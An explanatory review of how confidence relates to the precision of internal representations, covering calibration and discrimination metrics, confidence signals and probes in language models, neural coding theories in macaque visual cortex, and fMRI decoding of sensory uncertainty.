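# Reading confidence from the precision of internal representations, in brains and in AI models

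## What confidence, uncertainty and precision are, and how each is measured

Confidence is the judged probability that one's own answer or choice is correct. Psychologists have asked people for such judgements since the 1880s, and researchers now also ask language models, the programs behind chatbots. One account is that people's confidence comes from how precisely the brain represents what they are judging. Researchers have more recently asked whether anything comparable happens inside a language model. That question is harder to state, partly because neuroscientists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers use "confidence", "certainty" and "uncertainty" to mean different things.

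A person who glimpses a faint line might report that it leans 30° from vertical and say how sure they are. A language model might name the year of a treaty and add "90%". These confidence reports are informative only if they depend on something inside the person or model that differs between occasions that deserve high confidence and occasions that deserve low confidence. In the person, it could be how precisely the angle can be inferred from activity in visual brain areas, which may change from glance to glance even when the line stays the same. In the model, it would have to be some property of the numbers it computes on the way to the answer. If the model wrote "90%" after every answer, its user couldn't use that number to tell good answers from bad ones.

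### Certainty about a variable and confidence in a choice

Evidence from the senses is noisy, so any one glimpse is compatible with a range of angles. Bayes' rule turns the glimpse into a posterior distribution, meaning the probabilities of the possible values given the evidence:

$$p(s \mid x) \propto p(x \mid s)\, p(s)$$

Here $s$ is the true angle, $x$ is the noisy measurement, and $p(s)$ is what the observer expected beforehand. Uncertainty is the spread of this distribution. Precision is the inverse of its variance, so a standard deviation of 5° corresponds to a precision of 1/25 and one of 10° to a precision of 1/100. (How neurons could carry such a distribution is a separate matter, and theories differ.)

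Confidence, unlike certainty, exists only relative to a choice. In *Metacognition and Confidence*, Fleming (2024) uses "confidence" for belief in the success of one's own judgement or action, and "certainty" for belief about anything else, such as the angle of a line. Confidence is therefore part of metacognition, a system's assessment of its own states and performance.

Not everyone uses the terms this way. Meyniel, Sigman and Mainen (2015), in *Confidence as Bayesian Probability*, call both quantities confidence. "Distributional" confidence is implicit in the shape of a whole distribution, and "summary" confidence is a single number that the brain reads out of that distribution, much as a statistician computes a standard deviation from data.

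An example with four possible answers shows how confidence differs from uncertainty. If an observer gives the answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, confidence in the best answer is 0.6. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.13, confidence is still 0.6, but the observer is much more uncertain about the answer. These answers have no order, so variance is meaningless for them. Entropy, $-\sum p \log_2 p$, measures their spread instead, and is 0.97 bits in the first case and 1.6 bits in the second. Most questions that people ask language models also have unordered answers.

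### A worked example

An observer has to say whether a line leans clockwise or counterclockwise of a boundary. The evidence points to an angle 8° clockwise of it, so the observer answers "clockwise". Confidence is then the share of the posterior distribution that lies on the clockwise side. If the distribution is a normal curve, all angles were equally likely beforehand, and the observer knows how noisy their own vision is, this works out as

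$$\text{confidence} = \Phi\left(\frac{\text{distance from the boundary}}{\text{noise}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the noise is its standard deviation.

| Distance from boundary | Noise | Probability that the choice is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 8° | 5° | 0.95 |
| 8° | 10° | 0.79 |
| 2° | 5° | 0.66 |
| 15° | 5° | 0.999 |
| 16° | 10° | 0.95 |

Precision alone does not determine confidence in a two-way choice, because confidence also depends on how far the evidence falls from the boundary. At a distance of 8°, doubling the noise from 5° to 10° lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.79. But with the noise fixed at 5°, confidence ranges from 0.66 to nearly 1 depending only on distance. Confidence should even be lower for a precise representation close to the boundary (2° away, with 5° of noise) than for an imprecise one farther from it (8° away, with 10° of noise).

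Precision alone can determine confidence when the task is to estimate an angle. This task has no decision boundary, so confidence is naturally the chance that the estimate is close enough to the truth. The chance of being within 5° is 0.68 with 5° of noise and 0.38 with 10°, whatever the angle. Meyniel and colleagues treat precision as the natural summary of confidence in a continuous quantity, provided the penalty for an error grows with its square. If errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other, the shape of the distribution matters as well as its width.

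Experimenters can separate sensory uncertainty from confidence in a choice. Fleming describes a brain-imaging experiment by Bang and Fleming in which people watched a cloud of moving dots, then saw a boundary and judged the direction of motion against it. The share of dots moving together set the sensory uncertainty, and the position of the boundary set the difficulty of the choice. Activity in visual and parietal areas varied with sensory uncertainty, while activity in an area of the medial prefrontal cortex showed the pattern expected of confidence in the choice. Fleming cautions that the experiment inferred uncertainty from the display and did not measure it in the brain, so the visual areas may just have been responding to the dots.

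### Getting at precision and confidence from outside

Behavioural measures give only the average precision across trials. An experimenter can show a viewer the same line a hundred times and measure the spread of the viewer's estimates of its angle, but the spread doesn't show whether the viewer's representation was more precise on trial 12 than on trial 13. Measuring precision on a single trial requires a decoder, a statistical procedure that here infers the angle and the uncertainty around it from recorded brain activity.

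Reports of confidence include ratings on a scale, bets and refusals to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points, an error earns nothing, and skipping the question earns 6. Someone who wants the most points should skip whenever their confidence is below 0.6, so their choice to skip or answer indicates whether their confidence was below or above that level. Meyniel and colleagues warn that a dislike of risk or of losses also affects these choices.

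The method does not require language, so it can be used with animals. *Predicting the Accuracy of a Decision* (Fetsch, Kiani and Shadlen, 2014) reviews work in which monkeys judged whether dots were moving left or right. On a random half of the trials, after the dots had gone, the monkeys could take a small guaranteed reward instead of answering. They were more accurate when they turned down the sure reward than when it was not offered, even among trials with identical dots. The display cannot explain this difference, so the monkeys' choice of whether to take the sure reward must have depended on something that varied inside them. It could have been precision but, as the worked example shows, it could equally have been how far the evidence lay from the boundary.

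### Three relations that are easy to run together

A claim that someone's confidence is "good" can refer to any of three links, and each requires different data.

Testing whether more precise representations go with fewer errors requires a measure of precision and a record of right and wrong answers, but no confidence reports. More precise representations often do go with fewer errors, but not always. If an illusion shifts every percept 10° clockwise, a line that leans 2° counterclockwise will look 8° clockwise, and an observer with 5° of noise will misjudge its direction about 95% of the time while feeling quite sure. Fleming notes that confidence often follows illusions in this way. For this reason, some researchers now define confidence as the probability that one would make the same choice again, whether or not that choice is correct.

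To test whether reported confidence follows precision, researchers check whether people report higher confidence on the trials where their representation is more precise. The right answer is irrelevant to this test, so someone who rates their confidence far too low on every judgement can still show a perfect link.

Report and accuracy are linked if confident answers are more often right. This is by far the easiest of the links to study because it doesn't require measuring anything inside the person or the model, but it also reveals the least about mechanism. A viewer could simply give low confidence ratings to faint lines, and so be less confident where they make more errors, without using the precision of any internal representation. Precision and reported confidence would still correlate, because faint lines also produce blurred representations. Researchers usually guard against this by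 comparing trials with the same stimulus.

### Calibration, discrimination and resolution

Fetsch and colleagues point out that accuracy is a property of many decisions, while confidence belongs to a single one. A forecaster who says "90%" and turns out wrong has not necessarily made a mistake, so confidence has to be scored over many answers. There are two kinds of score, and they can disagree completely.

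Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and the observed frequency of being right. Of the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the proportion correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

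$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high confidence is on average. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

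A forecaster who says "30%" every morning in a place where it rains on 30% of days has a calibration error of zero. But the AUROC is 0.5, because wet and dry days get the same number, so nobody could use the forecast to decide when to carry an umbrella. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), a paper on the theory of forecasting, makes the general point that the long-run frequency of an event is always a reliable forecast of it.

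The opposite case comes from Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*. Someone takes a quiz, gets 60% right, and rates every right answer at 90% and every wrong one at 80%. These ratings are badly calibrated and yet separate right from wrong without a single slip. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), takes in both aspects. It splits into the variance of the outcomes, plus a calibration term, minus resolution, where resolution is how much the proportion correct differs between one confidence level and another. Working through the quiz gives these figures, with low values better for ECE and the Brier score:

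| Ratings on a quiz with 60% correct | ECE | AUROC | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% if right, 80% if wrong | 0.38 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 100% if right, 0% if wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.24 | 0 |

The uninformative ratings in the top row have a slightly better Brier score than the informative ones in the middle row. But anyone who noticed the pattern in the middle row could relabel 90 as 100 and 80 as 0 to get the bottom row, whereas no relabelling would improve the top row.

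In language models also, rescaling confidence scores can improve their calibration without improving how well they separate correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the confidence that four models stated had calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27. An order-preserving correction, fitted on separate questions, reduced these errors to between 0.005 and 0.032. It could not improve the AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

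Resolution and discrimination usually go together, but resolution doesn't depend on whether the forecasts point in the right direction. According to *Forecast Verification*, a guide from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, even wrong forecasts have resolution if they sort events into groups with different outcomes. A forecaster who gave a 90% chance of rain before every dry day and a 10% chance before every wet one would have excellent resolution and an AUROC of zero.

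Low calibration error can therefore make a model's confidence look more informative than it is when that confidence hardly varies. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared two signals on 842 questions, of which small models from the Qwen2.5 family got 28% right. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among ten sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070), but only half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064), because after rescaling it stayed close to the base rate. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. For a third signal in the same comparison, it was 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10.

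A weakness of AUROC is that it varies with the difficulty of the task. Someone guessing at chance has no basis for telling lucky guesses from unlucky ones, however good their self-knowledge. Fleming and Lau therefore recommend a ratio, meta-*d*′/*d*′, which compares how well a person's confidence separates correct answers from errors with how well an ideal observer's could at the same level of performance. A value of 0.7 means that the confidence ratings reflect only 70% of the evidence available for the decision. The correction is imperfect. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on six large datasets. All of them fell, as they should, when Rahnev deliberately corrupted a few per cent of the ratings, but many still depended strongly on task performance.

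### What there is to measure in a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. These token probabilities are the easiest internal signal to access, and they can be much more informative than the confidence a model states in its output. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026), a small model identified food in degraded photographs. On heavily blurred images, it was right 92% of the time. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, while the average probability of the tokens in its answer had an AUROC of 0.95. The gap is wide, but the exact figures are unreliable because they rest on roughly eight errors in about 100 photographs. On very dark images,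 accuracy fell to 22%, but stated confidence stayed at 0.87 and token probability barely changed.

Behind the token probabilities lies a stack of layers. At each position in the text the model holds a vector, often of several thousand numbers, and each layer adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

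where the attention part brings in information from other positions in the text and the feed-forward part transforms what is already at this one. The vector $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$. Only the last one feeds directly into the token probabilities, so earlier hidden states may hold information that never reaches the output.

Researchers find out what a hidden state contains by fitting a probe, a simple classifier or regression that takes the hidden state's vector as input. A correctness probe predicts whether the model's answer is right, and a report probe predicts the confidence the model will state. Researchers fit the probe on one set of questions and test it on another, because the vector has thousands of numbers and the probe could otherwise memorise the cases. Success on new questions shows that a weighted sum of those numbers can extract the information, but not that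 the model uses it.

A probe can also succeed by picking up on the wording of the question. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model answered, to predict whether its sampled answers would disagree in meaning. For factual questions, the probes often worked within the first layer or two. But in 9 of the 11 combinations of model and factual question set, the probe at the earliest layer where it worked did no better than a classifier based only on which words the question contained. Like the viewer with the rule about faint lines, such a probe may be detecting what makes a question look hard, which an outsider could see without examining the model's internals.

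## How neural activity can carry the precision of what it represents

To read precision from a single trial, a researcher needs some idea of which feature of neural activity carries it. Theorists have proposed the total number of spikes, the variability of activity over time, and fluctuations in how strongly neurons respond. Most of the evidence comes from two neighbouring areas of the macaque monkey's brain, V2 and the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex.

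### Tuning curves, noise and Fisher information

Neurons communicate by spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. A typical V1 neuron fires most when a line in its part of the visual field is at the neuron's preferred angle, and fires less as the line turns away from that angle. A plot of the neuron's average response against angle is its tuning curve, which is often roughly bell-shaped. One neuron's response is ambiguous, because a faint line at the preferred angle and a bold line 20° away might evoke the same number of spikes. A population of neurons with different preferred angles can resolve the ambiguity.

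The responses are also noisy. The same line might evoke seven spikes on one trial and twelve on the next. In the simplest model, Poisson noise, the variance of the spike count equals its mean, so a neuron that averages nine spikes has a standard deviation of three. The ratio of variance to mean is called the Fano factor, which is 1 for Poisson noise.

Experimenters who can show a stimulus many times often summarise how precisely the responses pin it down by their Fisher information:

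$$I(s) = \mathrm{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\log p(r \mid s)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $r$ is the neural response and $s$ is the angle. No unbiased estimate of the angle can have a variance below $1/I(s)$. For a single Poisson neuron with tuning curve $f$, the Fisher information $I(s)$ is $f'(s)^2/f(s)$. It is zero at the peak of the tuning curve, where a small rotation of the line barely changes the response, and higher on the flanks. Fisher information is an average over all the responses a stimulus might evoke, so it doesn't give the precision on a single trial, and neither does the spread of a viewer's estimates.

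### Spike counts: probabilistic population codes

In 2006, Ma, Beck, Latham and Pouget proposed that the spikes that indicate a line's angle also carry the precision of that angle, in a scheme called a probabilistic population code. The derivation is simplest for neurons with independent Poisson noise and Gaussian tuning curves of equal width, spaced evenly and closely across all angles. Neuron $i$ has preferred angle $s_i$ and average response

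$$f_i(s) = g\,\exp\left(-\frac{(s-s_i)^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the width of the tuning curve and $g$ is the gain, the overall strength of the response, which rises with the contrast of the line. The probability of a set of spike counts $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ is a product of Poisson probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(r \mid s) = \sum_i r_i \log f_i(s) - \sum_i f_i(s) + \text{const}$$

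Because the tuning curves cover the angles evenly, $\sum_i f_i(s)$ is the same for every angle and drops out. Putting the tuning curve into the remaining sum gives

$$\log p(r \mid s) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\sum_i r_i\,(s-s_i)^2 + \text{const}$$

If all angles were equally likely beforehand, this is also the logarithm of the posterior distribution, up to a constant. It is quadratic in $s$, so the posterior is a normal curve, and completing the square gives its mean and variance:

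$$\text{mean} = \frac{\sum_i r_i s_i}{N}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{N}, \qquad N = \sum_i r_i$$

Each spike is equivalent to a separate measurement of the angle with a standard deviation of $\sigma_t$, and averaging $N$ measurements divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{N}$. With a tuning width $\sigma_t$ of 20°, 16 spikes give a posterior standard deviation of 5°, and 64 spikes give 2.5°. In the earlier example of a line 8° clockwise of a boundary, 16 spikes would justify the confidence of 0.95, and four spikes would justify only 0.79.

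The gain does not appear in the result, so a downstream circuit can recover the precision without information about the line's contrast. Precision is $N/\sigma_t^2$ and $\sigma_t$ is fixed, so the circuit only has to add up all the spikes. It can combine evidence from two populations in the same way. If one fires 16 spikes and the other fires 64, pooling them gives 80 spikes and a standard deviation of 2.2°, as Bayes' rule requires.

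Bays (2016), in *A signature of neural coding at human perceptual limits*, tested whether spike count could account for human confidence. Eight people saw a striped patch for a tenth of a second, turned a bar to match its angle and rated their confidence. Bays fitted a population model to their errors alone, then split the simulated trials into those with many spikes and those with few. The difference in precision between these two groups matched the difference between people's high-confidence and low-confidence trials about as well as when the simulated trials were split by the true width of the posterior. But spike count accounted for only 42% of the variance in the posterior's precision. Because angles wrap around, the posterior in this model also depends on how close together the preferred angles of the spiking neurons are. For example, two spikes from neurons with preferred angles 90°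 apart cancel, leaving every angle equally likely.

Correlated noise also changes the formula, because spikes that fluctuate together are not independent measurements. If the variances and correlations all grow in proportion to the gain, precision still rises in proportion to activity, but the circuit must weight the spike counts according to the correlations before summing them. Bays notes that spontaneous firing and correlations between neurons with similar preferred angles both increase the activity needed for a given precision.

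Some correlations limit precision. Suppose that noise early in the visual system shifts the whole pattern of activity sideways, as a real rotation of the line would, and that these shifts have a standard deviation of 4°. No circuit can distinguish such a shift from a rotation. With 64 spikes, the variance is $2.5^2 + 4^2$, so the standard deviation is 4.7°, and more spikes cannot bring it below 4°. A circuit that only counted spikes would still estimate a standard deviation of 2.5°, and so would be overconfident.

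#### Evidence from monkeys

If V1 carries a posterior distribution that the rest of the brain uses, a monkey's decisions should depend on the width of that distribution, even across trials with the same stimulus. Walker, Cotton, Ma and Tolias tested this in 2020. Two macaques saw a grating and judged which of two categories it came from. Both categories had the same central angle, but the standard deviation was 3° in one and 15° in the other. The monkeys should therefore have chosen the narrow category whenever the grating's angle looked close enough to the centre. The best cut-off depends on their uncertainty, and is 6.7° from the centre with sensory noise of 2.5° and 8.9° with noise of 5°.

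The researchers recorded from a population of V1 neurons with an array of electrodes, and trained a neural network to decode from each trial's activity a function showing how likely each angle was. The width of this function varied from trial to trial. A model that used the varying width predicted the monkeys' choices better than one that assumed a fixed width. The varying-width model's predictions got worse when the researchers swapped the functions' shapes between trials with the same angle and contrast, so the contrast of the display cannot explain the result. In their review *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2023) call this control for the stimulus elegant, but warn that an internal factor such as attention could still affect both the neural activity and the choice.

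The experiment is good evidence that V1 activity contains usable information about uncertainty on single trials. It is weaker evidence for the spike-count formula, because the neural network could use any pattern in the activity, not just the total count. The simple form of the code also requires a neuron's variance to stay in fixed proportion to its mean when contrast changes, but in V1 neurons it does not.

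### Variability over time: sampling codes

Hoyer and Hyvärinen proposed in the early 2000s that the variability of neural activity represents uncertainty. In this scheme, called a sampling code, the activity of a population of neurons at any instant represents one possible interpretation of the image. The activity moves between interpretations over time and spends the most time on the most probable ones, so it varies more when the image is unclear.

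Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016) applied this idea to V1 in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*. In their model, an image is a weighted sum of simple oriented features, multiplied by an overall contrast, plus noise. Each neuron's membrane potential, the voltage that drives its spiking, represents a sample of one feature's strength. A low-contrast image gives little information about these strengths, so the samples mostly follow prior expectations and vary widely. With a blank screen, the samples come from prior expectations alone, so spontaneous activity has a function in this model.

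To recover the uncertainty, a downstream circuit would have to measure how much the activity varies from moment to moment, which takes time. Membrane potentials provide a new independent sample roughly every 20 milliseconds. A tenth of a second yields about five samples, and a standard deviation estimated from those is typically off by around 35%. Half a second yields about 25 samples and an error of around 14%. Spike counts take longer because they provide independent samples only every few hundred milliseconds. Orbán and colleagues suggest two ways around this. Several neurons that represent the same feature could supply several samples at once. Alternatively, the downstream area could draw its own samples of the decision along with the samples of the image, without ever computing the spread. The share of "clockwise" samples would then approximate the probability that the line leans clockwise.

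The theory predicts that variability should fall as contrast rises, because a clearer image leaves less uncertainty. Turning the line should change a neuron's average response but hardly affect its relative variability, because the image is equally clear at any angle. Orbán and colleagues found both patterns in recordings from V1 of awake macaques. The Fano factor fell with contrast, even when they compared responses with the same average spike count, and it stayed constant across angles. Neurons with similar average responses to stimuli also tended to fluctuate together when the screen was blank, which fits the theory.

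A V1 neuron responds directly only to a small region of the image, its receptive field, but the surrounding image helps establish the overall contrast and so should reduce uncertainty about the features inside that region. *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics* (Festa, Aschner and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the surrounding image also makes the neuron's responses less variable. In one awake macaque, the variability of 86 neurons, measured by the Fano factor, fell by 18.7% as a natural image grew from half the size of the receptive field to its full size, and by another 5.7% as it grew to twice that size. Average responses peaked near the size of the receptive field and then declined, so an image smaller than the receptive field and a larger one could evoke the same number of spikes. When spike counts were matched in this way, the Fano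 factor was 25.7% lower for the larger images. *Relating natural image statistics to patterns of response covariability* reports that the variability macaque V1 neurons share also changed with the surrounding image.

These recordings rule out a fixed ratio of variance to mean. They are weaker evidence on whether the brain uses variability as a measure of uncertainty, because the analysis relates variability to the stimulus and not to the monkeys' behaviour. Walker and colleagues note in their review that researchers test sampling codes against behaviour less often than they test population codes.

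### Fluctuations in gain

Some of the variability in spike counts comes from the random timing of spikes, which persists even when the image is perfectly clear. Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020), in *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, separate this part from fluctuations in gain and propose that only the latter carry uncertainty. In their model, a neuron's firing rate on each trial is its tuned response multiplied by a random gain with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of $\sigma_G$. If the average spike count is $\lambda$, the variance is

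$$\text{variance} = \lambda + \sigma_G^2\,\lambda^2$$

The first term is Poisson noise and the second comes from the gain.

The researchers analysed recordings from V1 and V2 of anaesthetised macaques that viewed mixtures of gratings. They made the angle harder to determine by lowering the contrast or mixing in a wider range of angles. For one neuron, lowering the contrast from 100% to 33% cut the Fisher information from 7.03 to 2.46 and raised the gain variability, $\sigma_G$, from 0.10 to 0.25. For most neurons, gain variability rose with uncertainty (measured as the inverse of Fisher information), with a median correlation of 0.49. Neurons whose gain variability responded strongly to reduced contrast also tended to respond strongly to the wider range of angles, which suggests that gain variability is linked to uncertainty itself rather than to contrast.

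A further comparison used visual textures. V2 neurons distinguish between textures in a way that V1 neurons do not, so only the gain of V2 neurons should become more variable when an image lacks a definite texture. The results matched this prediction.

Hénaff and colleagues attribute the effect to normalisation, a well-known process that divides each neuron's response by the activity of surrounding neurons. If the divisor is noisy, the noise has more effect when the divisor is small, as it is for a faint image. Gain variability would then rise with uncertainty without the brain explicitly calculating probabilities.

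The gain changes slowly. If it fluctuated quickly, longer counting periods would average the fluctuations out. The researchers counted spikes over periods from 62.5 milliseconds to one second, and a model with slow gain fitted better in 85.5% of comparisons. Each neuron therefore has roughly one gain value per trial, which is not enough to calculate a variance. A downstream circuit would have to compare neurons instead. It could measure the variance of spike counts across a group of neurons with the same preferred angle, subtract the variance that Poisson noise would produce, and divide by the squared average count to estimate $\sigma_G^2$. V1 suits this procedure because neurons with the same preferred angle sit together in columns.

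In simulations with 250 neurons, decoded gain variability almost perfectly predicted the size of errors in the decoded angle. The link was weaker but still substantial when the readout used less than a tenth of a second of activity and the neurons shared two-thirds of their gain variance. If they shared all of it, every neuron in a group would have the same gain, so the procedure would fail.

Slow changes in gain are a problem for the idea that each neuron samples over time, although they could be compatible with a version that spreads the samples across neurons. However, the monkeys were anaesthetised, and Orbán and colleagues point out that anaesthesia produces slow, synchronised fluctuations that can strongly affect measures of variability. Hénaff and colleagues also had no behavioural data to compare with the recordings. They suggest testing whether gain variability predicts errors across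 repetitions of the same stimulus.

### Why the choice of code matters

A readout designed for one code can rank precision in the wrong order if the brain uses another. The Poisson populations that fired 16 and 64 spikes have spike-count variances of about 16 and 64, so a researcher who treated raw variance as uncertainty would call the second population's estimate less certain, although its posterior is half as wide. If the brain uses a sampling code, a researcher who treated spike count as precision could mistake an uncertain estimate for a precise one. In the model of Festa and colleagues, a strongly present feature can produce a high average response with a wide posterior, while an absent feature produces a low response with a narrow one.

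Smaller differences in how variability is measured also matter. The Fano factor doesn't correct for how strongly a neuron responds, and under the gain model it equals $1 + \sigma_G^2\lambda$. A neuron that averages 25 spikes with $\sigma_G$ of 0.10 and one that averages 4 spikes with $\sigma_G$ of 0.25 both have a Fano factor of 1.25. This is why Hénaff and colleagues found no systematic relation between uncertainty and the Fano factor in the same recordings where gain variability tracked uncertainty. Orbán and Festa avoided the problem by comparing responses with matched average spike counts.

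Lowering the contrast reduces spike counts and raises both the mean-matched Fano factor and gain variability. All three readouts indicate lower precision, so this test cannot show which code is right. Enlarging an image beyond the receptive field is more useful because it reduces both a neuron's average response and its Fano factor. Precision then appears lower when read from the neuron's spike count but higher when read from its variability.

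With a flexible decoder like the one in the 2020 monkey experiment, researchers don't have to assume a particular code in advance, but they need a lot of data. With brain scanners, which pool the activity of many thousands of neurons, they have to assume more about the noise. A flexible decoder may also extract information that no downstream circuit uses, so even an accurate measure of the precision available in V1 can differ from the precision an animal uses to make its decision.

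## Decoding precision from brain recordings

Researchers can rarely put electrodes into a healthy person's visual cortex, so most evidence about precision in people comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity by a few seconds. In *Sensory uncertainty decoded from visual cortex predicts behavior* (2015), van Bergen, Ma, Pratte and Jehee introduced a way to turn one trial's scan into a posterior distribution over the angle of a grating the person had just seen. The width of this distribution is the decoded uncertainty.

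### The experiment

Eighteen volunteers saw a faint grating for 1.5 seconds, in a ring around the point they were looking at. A bar appeared 6.5 seconds later, and they had four seconds to turn it to match the grating's angle. Each person made between 180 and 324 of these judgements, with an average error of about 6°. The researchers measured activity in visual areas V1, V2 and V3, in voxels 2.2 mm across. They averaged the signal over a period that ended when the bar appeared, so turning the bar could not affect the measurement.

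The gratings differed in angle but had the same contrast, size and duration. A link between decoded uncertainty and people's errors therefore can't arise just because faint gratings are harder to see. Differences in decoded uncertainty must come from something else, such as lapses of attention, random neural activity or scanner noise.

### From voxel responses to a posterior distribution

A voxel contains many thousands of neurons, with all possible preferred angles. If the preferences were perfectly balanced, the voxel would respond equally to every angle. They usually aren't, so most voxels respond slightly more to some angles than to others. The model treats a voxel's response as a weighted sum of the activity of eight idealised populations of neurons, plus noise:

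$$b_i = \sum_{k=1}^{8} W_{ik}\,\bigl(g_k(s) + \eta_k\bigr) + \nu_i$$

Here $b_i$ is the response of voxel $i$, $s$ is the angle of the grating, and $W_{ik}$ is the weight of population $k$ in that voxel. Each population has a tuning curve

$$g_k(s) = \max\left(0,\ \cos\left(\frac{\pi}{90}(s - \varphi_k)\right)\right)^5$$

which peaks at a preferred angle $\varphi_k$ and falls to half its height about 15° away. The preferred angles are 22.5° apart. The noise $\eta_k$ arises in population $k$ and has variance $\sigma^2$. The noise $\nu_i$ arises in the voxel and has variance $\tau_i^2$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between any two voxels.

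Noise in a population reaches every voxel in which that population has some weight, so voxels with similar weights fluctuate together. Adding up all the sources of noise gives the covariance matrix

$$\Omega = (1-\rho)\,\mathrm{diag}(\tau^2) + \rho\,\tau\tau^{\mathsf T} + \sigma^2 W W^{\mathsf T}$$

The $(1-\rho)$ term is noise specific to each voxel, the $\rho\,\tau\tau^{\mathsf T}$ term is noise common to all voxels, and $\sigma^2 W W^{\mathsf T}$ is noise that voxels share because their tuning is similar. Each person had roughly 2,000 voxels, which make about two million pairs, and a few hundred trials are far too few to estimate a separate covariance for every pair. Once the weights are known, the formula leaves only one $\tau_i$ per voxel, plus $\rho$ and $\sigma$, to estimate.

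To fit the model, the researchers set aside one run of 18 trials for testing and trained on the rest. They estimated the weights with an ordinary regression of the voxel responses on the eight tuning curves. They then subtracted the predicted responses from the actual ones and searched for the values of $\tau$, $\rho$ and $\sigma$ that made the leftover noise most probable. They repeated this with each run set aside in turn, so they decoded every trial using a model fitted only to other runs.

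For each test trial, the fitted model gives $p(b \mid s)$, the probability of the observed responses $b$ if the angle was $s$. It treats the responses as normally distributed with mean $f(s) = W g(s)$ and covariance $\Omega$. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior $p(s \mid b)$, the probability of each angle given the responses. The experiment used all angles about equally often, so the prior is flat and the posterior is $p(b \mid s)$ rescaled so that the probabilities of all angles add up to one. The mean of the posterior is the decoded angle, and its standard deviation is the decoded uncertainty. Both calculations treat lines at 0° and 180° as the same.

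It may seem odd that the width can change from trial to trial when the noise covariance is the same on all of them. Writing out the logarithm of the posterior shows why it does:

$$\log p(s \mid b) = f(s)^{\mathsf T}\,\Omega^{-1} b - \tfrac{1}{2} f(s)^{\mathsf T}\,\Omega^{-1} f(s) + \text{const}$$

Only the term $f(s)^{\mathsf T}\,\Omega^{-1} b$ depends on the trial. It measures how well the observed pattern matches the pattern expected for each angle. The posterior is narrow when the match is strong for a few neighbouring angles and poor for the others, and wide when the pattern is weak or different voxels match different angles. For example, if the match follows a cosine curve across angles and the other term is constant, the posterior has a standard deviation of 10.5° when the cosine's amplitude is 8 and 15.5° when it is 4.

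### Testing the decoded uncertainty

Across the 18 people, the decoded angle correlated with the angle shown (r = 0.69). This shows that the scans contain information about the angle, but not that the widths are meaningful.

To test the widths, the researchers sorted each person's trials into four bins, from low to high decoded uncertainty, and calculated the average width and the spread of the decoder's errors in each bin. The errors spread more widely in bins with wider distributions, as they should if the widths are meaningful, with a correlation of 0.91. Decoded uncertainty also correlated with the spread of people's own errors in turning the bar, at 0.31. These correlations are between averages over many trials, so 0.91 doesn't mean the decoder could predict the size of its error on a single trial.

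The lower correlation is the more important result. An fMRI signal contains noise from the scanner, from breathing and heartbeat, and from head and eye movements. On a trial with a lot of scanner noise, the decoder would tend to produce both a wide distribution and a large error. Scanner noise alone could therefore produce a high correlation between the two, but it could not make the volunteer misjudge the grating. The correlation of 0.31 therefore suggests that some of the decoded uncertainty comes from the brain. *Modeling correlated noise is necessary to decode uncertainty* (van Bergen and Jehee, 2017) draws a similarly modest conclusion, that decoded distributions reflect uncertainty in the underlying neural populations "at least to some degree".

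Scanner noise also weakens the measured correlation between decoded uncertainty and behaviour. If it accounted for half of the variance in decoded uncertainty, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.42. A weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that the brain ignores precision. Blinks and head movements are harder to dismiss than scanner noise because they could disturb both the scan and the person's view of the grating.

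### Why the decoder has to model correlated noise

Most earlier fMRI decoders assumed that noise was independent across voxels. Suppose that 100 voxels have the same tuning and that noise shifts the angle each one indicates with a standard deviation of 20°. If the noise is independent, their average has a standard deviation of 2°. If the noise has a correlation of 0.2 between any two voxels, the standard deviation is 9.1°, and adding more voxels can't bring it below 8.9°. A decoder that assumed independence would still compute a standard deviation of 2°.

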